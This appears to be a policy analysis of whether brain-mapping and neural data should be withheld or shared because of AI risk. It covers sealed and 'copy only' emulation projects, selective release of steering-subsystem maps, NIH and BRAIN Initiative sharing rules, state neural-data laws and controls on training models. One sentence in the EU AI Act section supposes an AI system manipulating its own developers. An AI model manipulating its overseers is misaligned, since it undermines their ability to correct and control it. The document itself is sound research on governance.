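Some forms of secrecy are less extreme. At the 2023 workshop near Oxford, Lisa Thiergart of SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, said that confidentiality was an important consideration for technical insights about emulation. She acknowledged that spreading information about advanced technology widely could be disastrous, and thought people should look for more cautious ways to share it. Foresight Institute's report on the workshop includes her concern but no policy on releasing data. The workshop's top award went to a planned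 survey of scanning methods, meant to help funders choose which ones to develop, and the institute put recordings of the talks online.

### Copying without extracting principles

A project could also try to avoid making the dangerous discoveries. Benson-Tilsen describes a "copy only" project, in which researchers would copy a brain without trying to understand it. They would not look for general algorithms, write short descriptions of how circuits work or build accurate models of small pieces. His example uses an imaginary scanner that records every atom in a brain so that a computer can simulate them. If the simulation failed, the team would disband and share nothing.

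Benson-Tilsen doesn't think any real project could keep to these rules. Nobody has such a scanner or a computer that could run the result, and nearly every suggestion for making emulation practical involves working at a higher level than atoms. Researchers would end up testing small models, training a network to fill in missing data, or working out how one type of neuron behaves. He admits that he gives little argument for this, but the evidence from flies supports him. Minnick and colleagues had to trace a fault to one class of synapse before their simulated fly could learn properly, and a rule against studying parts of the brain would have stopped them.

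Even a project that copied brains without trying to understand them would produce dangerous tools. A machine that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex, and the machine's owner can train that piece as part of an AI system. Copying without understanding gives no protection once the scanner or the scans become public, because other people can study what the project's researchers chose to ignore. The project would also have to be sealed, and would face the same difficulties as any other sealed project.

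A laboratory could preserve and scan tissue now, keep the images private, and delay the analysis until people had a better idea of how dangerous it was. This might be a useful temporary rule for data collection, and it would fit Eckersley and Sandberg's preference for scanning first, but it would cost a lot and give scientists few results.

### Publishing the drives and withholding the cortex

Under selective release, a funder would pay for maps of the steering subsystem (mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem) and publish them, but withhold new results about how the cortex learns. Byrnes also prefers that discoveries about the steering subsystem come before those about cortical learning, though he sees little point in withholding a map of the mouse cortex. The policy suits someone who shares his hopes for maps of the steering subsystem but finds Benson-Tilsen's fears about the cortex more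 convincing than Byrnes does.

The advantage of selective release is that each part of a dataset can be judged separately. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a whole-brain map would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points by teaching people about alignment, but increase it by 0.06 points by helping AI developers understand the cortex and by 0.01 points in other ways. Publishing everything would then do slightly more harm than good. If withholding the cortex removed the 0.06 points of harm and a fifth of the benefit, publishing the rest would reduce the risk by 0.04 points and add only 0.01, which would be better than publishing everything or nothing.

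The boundary would be hard to draw because the two subsystems are closely connected. A laboratory could still share some information about those connections by stating which region each incoming connection came from, without publishing that region's internal wiring.

The laboratory would also have to decide whether to publish its methods. A better way to label and trace neurons in the hypothalamus will usually work in the cortex too, so if the laboratory published its methods, another group could use them to make the missing map of the cortex. If it didn't, other scientists couldn't fully check its results or map the drives of other species, which is much of what Marblestone and Payne want to do.

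Research results need a different release rule from brain maps. Byrnes's test is whether developers need a piece of knowledge to build AGI. Under that test, a laboratory could publish how a group of cells produces loneliness but withhold a rule for how connections change throughout the cortex. But the scientists who found such a rule would be leaving unpublished perhaps the most important discovery of their careers, and might reasonably expect someone else to publish it within a few years.

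### Stigma, treaties and safety branding

All these policies depend on other laboratories following them too. Benson-Tilsen has limited hopes for a treaty, professional norms and stigma. He accepts that nobody can stop people from thinking about how intelligence works, and he doesn't expect social pressure to hold back their ideas forever.

Byrnes points out that people have warned about AI since Alan Turing, and that almost nobody cared until superhuman AI seemed close. He thinks that even now the public is open only to narrow restrictions on the kind of AI it expects soon. A rule that covered basic research would have to apply to people who experiment with small models and post the results online, and he thinks regulators are so unlikely to attempt this that it isn't worth discussing. He cites an American attempt to control the export of an algorithm as a precedent. He says the controls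 were completely ineffective and that a court found them unconstitutional.

These objections are weaker for large brain-mapping projects. Someone can test a learning rule on a personal computer, but mapping a mouse brain takes many microscopes, years of work and tens of millions of dollars. Only a few funders can pay for this, and they could attach conditions without a treaty. They would have much less influence over how people used the maps after publication, so they would have to set the conditions before then.

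Conditions would also have to deal with projects that present themselves as good for safety. Byrnes says the researchers who most worry him often describe their work in terms such as "controllability", "robustness" and "interpretability". Some can even join campaigns against language models, because they dislike the models too. He gives the example of a researcher who left academic work on AI capabilities for an alignment training programme, then returned to the same kind of work for a higher salary at a nonprofit nominally focused on safety.

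Benson-Tilsen proposes extreme scepticism towards "safetywashing", though he admits this would be hard to put into practice. The term, modelled on "greenwashing", describes an organisation that does something harmful for its own reasons and advertises it as safe. Byrnes thinks the term doesn't fit researchers who are sincere but mistaken, whom he compares to environmentalists who harm the environment by blocking nuclear or renewable power. A funder who looks only for insincerity would approve such researchers, so it would be better to ask what a stranger with different aims could do with their results.

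Stigma would probably discourage conscientious researchers most and leave the field to people who cared less about the danger. It could also extend to research that Byrnes considers valuable, because few outsiders would distinguish a map of the hypothalamus from a map of the cortex.

A broader restraint would be to slow neuroscience and brain imaging as a whole. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* describes a case for holding off on this research until people better understand whether uploading is a good idea, but notes that these fields have many other uses. Neuroscience and imaging help doctors study and treat disease, so delaying both fields entirely would hold up a great deal of useful work in order to delay the small part that might be dangerous.

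### A finished map of a mouse

Suppose a laboratory completes a connectome of a whole mouse brain, with labels showing which transmitters and receptors each cell has. It then has to decide which of its raw images, traced neurons, molecular labels, software and protocols to publish.

| Proposal | What the laboratory would publish | Likely cost to medicine and science |
|---|---|---|
| Open methods, if computers can be secured | everything | no loss from withholding |
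| Sealed project | nothing until a human emulation works | other laboratories repeat the work or do without it, perhaps for decades |
| Copying without extracting principles | nothing, and its own staff wouldn't analyse the circuits | as above, and the laboratory makes no discoveries about disease either |
| Selective release | the hypothalamus and brainstem, with labels | research on appetite, sleep and stress benefits, but research on epilepsy, dementia and movement loses much of the data |
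| Norms against helping partial emulations | probably nothing, and ideally nobody would have made the map | scientists lose the map and perhaps some of the methods |

Byrnes, Marblestone and Payne would also publish all brain data, including data on the cortex, but their reason is to help alignment research, and they would publish whether or not computers can be secured. Benson-Tilsen would object to this proposal.

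Keeping brain maps secret would be expensive. Marblestone and Payne's budget comes to $30 million per brain, so ten laboratories that each had to make their own map would spend $300 million. More likely, most would never make one, because a researcher studying one small circuit can use a public map for almost nothing but could never justify paying to map a whole brain.

Selective release would hinder research less than full secrecy, but the laboratory would still withhold most of its mouse brain map. The learning subsystem, which it would keep secret, contains most of the mouse's neurons and includes regions that matter for Parkinson's disease and many other disorders.

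The laboratory could withhold only the data that would be new to AI developers. Much data on the mouse cortex is already public, so the most important addition might be the molecular labels on individual synapses, which could reveal something about how connections change. The laboratory could publish all the wiring and either withhold those labels or give them to approved users under conditions, as the US National Institutes of Health does with some human data. This would preserve much of the map's value for medicine. But Benson-Tilsen might still object to publishing the wiring, and Byrnes would probably consider the restriction unnecessary.

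This kind of restriction works only while the laboratory is ahead of its competitors. If a competitor with similar equipment is two years behind and plans to publish everything, withholding the labels delays the public release of such labels by about two years. Keeping the labels private would achieve little if the laboratory also published a detailed guide to making them, because the guide could help competitors catch up sooner.

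## Existing rules on sharing brain data

A laboratory that has mapped a mouse brain may not be free to choose among those policies. The BRAIN Initiative, a US programme led by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), requires laboratories it funds to put such maps in an archive for other scientists to use. Most rules that restrict brain data exist to protect the people who were scanned or recorded, so they don't apply to mice.

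### The duty to share

The BRAIN Initiative began in 2013 and has paid for data archives since 2017. NIH's *Notice of Data Sharing Policy for the BRAIN Initiative* (2019) made sharing compulsory for anyone who applied for funding after 1 March 2020, except fellowship applicants. Researchers generally send their data to an archive every six months. The archive keeps it private until they publish a paper that uses it or their funding ends, whichever comes first.

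The NIH BRAIN Initiative justified the rule by pointing out that the datasets are very expensive to collect, so other scientists should be able to compare and re-analyse them. The seven archives are cheap by comparison. *The BRAIN Initiative data-sharing ecosystem* (Iyer, Maxson Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that NIH had spent about $47 million on them by June 2024. The managers of OpenNeuro, the main archive for brain scans, counted 165 publications that had reused its data by the end of 2021, and estimated that the reuse had saved millions of dollars.

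OpenNeuro releases its public data under a licence that places no restrictions on reuse, so an AI company can train models on it. BossDB, the archive for electron microscopy, is more closely connected to AI because some of its support came from MICrONS, the mouse-cortex mapping programme whose funders hoped to improve machine learning.

The 2019 policy lists no penalties for researchers who don't share their data. But an NIH-wide policy that took effect in January 2023 allows the agency to end a grant if a researcher ignores an approved data plan. Both policies now apply, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Data Science and Informatics*. The NIH-wide policy also lets researchers propose limits on sharing for ethical, legal or technical reasons. A laboratory could try to argue that the risk from AI is an ethical reason, but it would have to persuade a funder that expects data to be shared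 by default.

European funders also favour open data, and *GDPR v open neuroimaging* notes that some, including the European Research Council, require it. The EU's general principle is that data should be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". But researchers who share human data must also comply with the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, and *Which infrastructure can I use to share human neuroimaging data* reports that many brain scan archives don't. The regulation doesn't apply to animal data.

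### NIH's plan to restrict human data

In December 2025 NIH proposed much tighter rules for sharing human data. The draft policy (NIH, 2025) lists eleven types of data that researchers could normally share only through controlled access, including genomic data, health data and images of the head. Functional brain scans count as images of the head. The draft doesn't mention EEG, although some EEG recordings would probably count as health data.

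An archive would have to review every request, confirm who was asking, meet strict security standards, and restrict access from "countries of concern", which include China and Russia. Asking users to register wouldn't be enough. Researchers could still share data openly if participants had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk to be very low.

Many neuroscientists objected. The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists challenge NIH's proposed human-data access policy* (2026) quotes a response from the ABCD Study, a large study of adolescent brain development. The ABCD group argued that the draft would cover nearly all NIH-funded research on people, whether or not anyone could identify them. The group also estimated that bringing archives up to the required standard could cost each institution hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Researchers at poorer institutions would suffer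 most. Anita Jwa of OpenNeuro called the controls disproportionate, because researchers already remove names and faces from scans, and a recent simulation found that the chance of identifying someone from such a scan was lower than earlier estimates. She and the ABCD group would prefer rules that depend on how sensitive the data is.

NIH has not yet decided. Comments closed on 18 March 2026, and in late November Harvard Medical School still listed the proposals as under consideration in its list of regulatory changes, *Immediate*.

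The draft would do little to reduce AI risk even if NIH adopted all of it. Its stated reasons are privacy and national security, and an American AI company could apply for access like anyone else. It also excludes non-human data. A human connectome would probably fall under the policy, since the draft covers data derived from human tissue. But a donor could agree to open release before dying, and an institution that considered only the donor's privacy might well approve the release.

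### Grading data by risk to the participant

The objectors' preferred alternative resembles a 2026 proposal in the journal *Brain*. In *Risk-calibrated sharing of human brain data*, Hendriks, Beckel-Mitchener and colleagues suggest grading data as lower, medium or higher risk. The grade depends on how likely someone is to identify the participants or link them to a group that could be harmed, and on what the data could realistically reveal about them, such as their future health or behaviour. Riskier data would need stronger safeguards on access, consent and use. They also argue that scientists have a strong ethical duty to share data because brain disorders do so much harm.

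This is a sensible way to protect participants, but a scheme designed around AI risk would sort data very differently. The judgments in this table are rough, and the last two columns depend on disputed questions covered in earlier sections.

| Dataset | Likely risk to participants | Possible help in building more capable AI | Possible help in influencing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse connectome with molecular labels | none | some, perhaps a lot | almost none |
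| Labelled connectome of an anonymous donor's cortex | lower | some, perhaps a lot | very little |
| 140 hours of scans from each of 100 volunteers | medium or higher | little | some |
| Scans and questionnaires from people with a rare disease | higher | very little | little |

Benson-Tilsen worries most about the datasets in the top two rows, which privacy reviewers would have the least reason to object to. The data in the bottom row needs the most privacy protection but would be nearly useless to anyone building AGI.

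The scheme's grades depend on what scientists can currently infer, so a dataset could move to a higher grade as methods improve. A review of AI risk would need the same flexibility, since a cortical map that nobody can run today might become much more useful once somebody works out the missing rules. But raising a dataset's grade doesn't recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

### Models trained on pooled recordings

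Privacy rules are harder to apply to brain data once developers combine it. A brain foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on a large collection of brain recordings. Developers can then adapt the model to tasks such as detecting seizures or decoding speech. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model trained on more than 40,000 hours of electrical recordings and another on 6,700 hours of fMRI.

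Much of this data comes from patients and volunteers who agreed to quite different uses. Temple University Hospital's archive holds EEG recordings from more than 14,000 patients, and Emotiv, which sells headsets and does marketing research, has combined the archive with its own users' data to train a model. Hanley and colleagues explain that American health-privacy and research-ethics rules stop applying once a hospital has removed the patients' identities and released the recordings. Developers previously needed labelled data for each task, so seizure recordings mostly went into seizure detectors. A foundation model can be trained without those labels, and a company could adapt one trained on the same recordings to monitor employees' attention.

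Hanley and colleagues recommend that developers who are unsure what a model can do keep it under controlled access, even if this delays some useful work. They also recommend that developers who combine datasets follow the strictest consent terms among them for now, and that developers give an explicit reason, open to outside review, for how they release a model. These safeguards would have applied to Meta's decision to let anyone download TRIBE v2. They group their concerns under privacy, consent, bias, benefit sharing and governance. They recognise that using brain data to improve general AI would create pressure to collect more of it, but they don't consider whether the resulting AI could be catastrophic.

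NIH already restricts generative models trained on controlled human genomic data. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats such a model as a derivative of that data. Approved researchers may train one with NIH's permission, but they can share its parameters only with other approved users and must delete the model when the project ends. NIH made the rule because models can memorise and reveal parts of their training data. NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) describes the halt on sharing as temporary.

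The rule doesn't cover brain scans. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting* (2026), NIH's neuroethics advisers have discussed related problems for brain models, including what should happen when someone withdraws consent after a model has learned from their data, and whether a trusted body should manage data on participants' behalf.

### Neural-data laws

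At least four US states have added neural data to their privacy laws: Colorado and California in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut in 2025. All four laws are now in force. They mainly affect companies that sell headsets and similar devices. Hanley and colleagues point out that the laws don't cover open scientific datasets or hospital archives.

The definitions leave further gaps. Colorado protects neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone, so a company that trained a persuasion model on recordings without names could fall outside the neural-data provision. California excludes information inferred from non-neural sources, so its definition wouldn't cover a model like Centaur, which learned only from behaviour. Connecticut protects only measurements of the central nervous system, which leaves out wristbands that read signals from nerves in the arm. Hanley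 and colleagues find it unclear whether every state law covers conclusions drawn from neural data or only the recordings.

The federal MIND Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in 2025, addresses a broader range of data, including behavioural and physical measurements that someone could use to infer a person's mental state. It therefore comes closer to covering the models of people discussed earlier. But it would mainly direct the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, to study the subject and recommend rules. It had not become law when Hanley and colleagues wrote in January 2026, and it will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it by then.

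The EU's AI Act regulates AI mostly by how people use it. A brain model used in hospitals or in hiring could count as high-risk, but Hanley and colleagues note that the Act barely addresses how developers combine data to train one. The Act also bans AI systems that use subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban addresses the danger of AI influence more directly than any neural-data law does, and it applies whether or not the system learned from brain data. But it would be hard to enforce against an AI system that was manipulating its own developers.

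### International standards and military use

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, advises against non-medical use in children, and warns against employers using neurotechnology to monitor their staff. The recommendation isn't legally binding. Chile had already gone further in 2021 by changing its constitution to protect brain activity and information drawn from it.

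A government that took these standards on mental privacy seriously would limit the collection of data that AI systems might use to influence people. The standards would do little to prevent a discovery about the cortex, which could come from research on animals or on volunteers who had fully consented.

The Human Brain Project, a ten-year European research programme that ended in 2023, came closer to considering what outsiders might do with brain research. In 2018, its ethics team published an opinion on "responsible dual use". Dual use usually means that a civilian technology also has military uses. The EU funded the project for civilian research only, but the ethics team argued that this restriction wasn't enough, because other people could later apply the results to political, security, intelligence or military purposes. The team wanted researchers and funders to think about such uses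 throughout a project. It was concerned about brain-inspired AI and robotics as well as devices connected to the brain.

This is the nearest precedent for reviewing brain research because of AI risk. Such a review can cover a mouse connectome or a learning rule, because it is based on what someone could do with the result, not whose brain it came from. But the opinion advised a project committed to open science, and it concerned harmful users. Benson-Tilsen also worries about well-meaning developers who build something they can't control, and a reviewer checking for use by armies and intelligence agencies could easily approve their work.

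### What the rules leave free

Checking the rules one by one mostly confirms that they leave animal maps, pooled data and trained models free.

| Rule | Animal connectomes | Pooled human data without names | Weights of trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRAIN Initiative sharing policy | researchers must share them | researchers must share it as far as consent allows | no mention |
| NIH's draft access policy | excluded | controls on individual records, perhaps none on summaries | no mention |
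| NIH's rule on generative models | excluded | applies only to controlled genomic data | approved users only, then deletion |
| State neural-data laws | excluded | mostly outside their scope | unclear |
| MIND Act (a bill) | no limits | a study first | a study first |
| UNESCO recommendation | no binding limits | no binding limits | no binding limits |
| EU AI Act | no limits | few limits | depends on the model and its use |

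The gap in the rules is widest for animal data. Eke, Ogoh and colleagues (2023), in *Time to consider animal data governance*, found no established legal framework anywhere for sharing or reusing it. All 12 neuroscientists they interviewed, who experiment on animals, thought it was time to consider one, citing differences in national laws and ethics, and the quality of the data. Some feared that researchers would move experiments to countries with weaker protections for animals. Rules written to solve that problem would check how a monkey had been treated, but might still allow the release of its whole connectome.

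The gap in the rules for pooled human data is partly deliberate. Legislators and funders lift restrictions on anonymous data because they want scientists to use it. This is reasonable as long as the data could harm only the people it came from.

### Controlling access to brain maps

Funders could extend controlled access to animal data without building much new infrastructure. BossDB and several other archives can already mark a dataset as controlled. OpenNeuro lets researchers keep new data private for 36 months, or 48 on request. An archive could use similar controls for the molecular labels on a map of the cortex.

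The cost would depend on how much data the controls covered. If 100 institutions each spent $500,000 to meet NIH's proposed security standards, the total would be $50 million, slightly more than NIH had spent on all seven archives by June 2024. Both inputs are invented, though $500,000 is within the ABCD group's range. A rule covering only mammalian connectomes would cost far less, because very few laboratories produce them. Scientists would still lose time waiting for approval, and some small laboratories wouldn't apply.

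Controlled access also tends to favour AI companies, the applicants that most need scrutiny. Hanley and colleagues warn that complicated procedures give an advantage to institutions with lawyers and administrators. AI companies have plenty of both. Unless reviewers consider what applicants plan to build, they could turn away a graduate student studying epilepsy and admit a company whose work was the reason for the controls.

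### Reviewing grants before the research begins

Biology already has a model for reviewing risky projects before they go ahead. In July 2026 the US government issued a policy on high-risk life sciences research, including experiments that could make germs more dangerous. Agencies were given 120 days to explain how they would apply it. According to Harvard Medical School, NIH had already identified some projects that might fall under the policy, and these remain paused until NIH issues its own requirements.

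A similar review of brain research would delay a lot of harmless work if it covered every proposal. As an invented example, suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals a year, ten of which would help someone build dangerous AI. If its reviewers catch eight of those ten but wrongly flag 5 per cent of the others, they will flag about 58 proposals, about 50 of them harmless. It would be better to review only projects that plan to map a large part of a mammal's brain or to work out how the cortex learns.

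Reviewers would also need criteria, and setting them is harder than finding the money. Biologists broadly agree that making a dangerous virus spread more easily is risky, but Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen, who both take AI risk very seriously, disagree about whether a mouse connectome is dangerous at all. A review could at least use Byrnes's test of whether developers need the knowledge to build AGI, and require applicants to apply it to each kind of data they plan to publish. This would add a few pages to an application for a project costing tens of millions of dollars.

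### Conditions on training AI

NIH could extend its rule on genomic models to models trained on brain recordings. Researchers could train models but share the weights only with approved users. This would suit models that predict how people respond, because anyone who has the weights can use them. However, other groups would need approval to test a model or build on it, so fewer results would be replicated and more work would be repeated. Deleting a model at the end of a project would be especially wasteful if training it had taken thousands of hours of recordings.

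A narrower condition would let scientists publish models for research but forbid anyone to use the data to train general-purpose AI. It would hinder science less, but it would be hard to enforce because a company can train a model in private. Membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data, might help auditors somewhat. Hanley and colleagues discuss it as a threat to privacy, and note that nobody has demonstrated it on brain foundation models. The condition also couldn't apply to data that OpenNeuro has already released without restrictions.

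Neither condition would stop a learning rule from spreading once somebody had published it. A funder worried about that discovery would have to act before publication, preferably before the research began.
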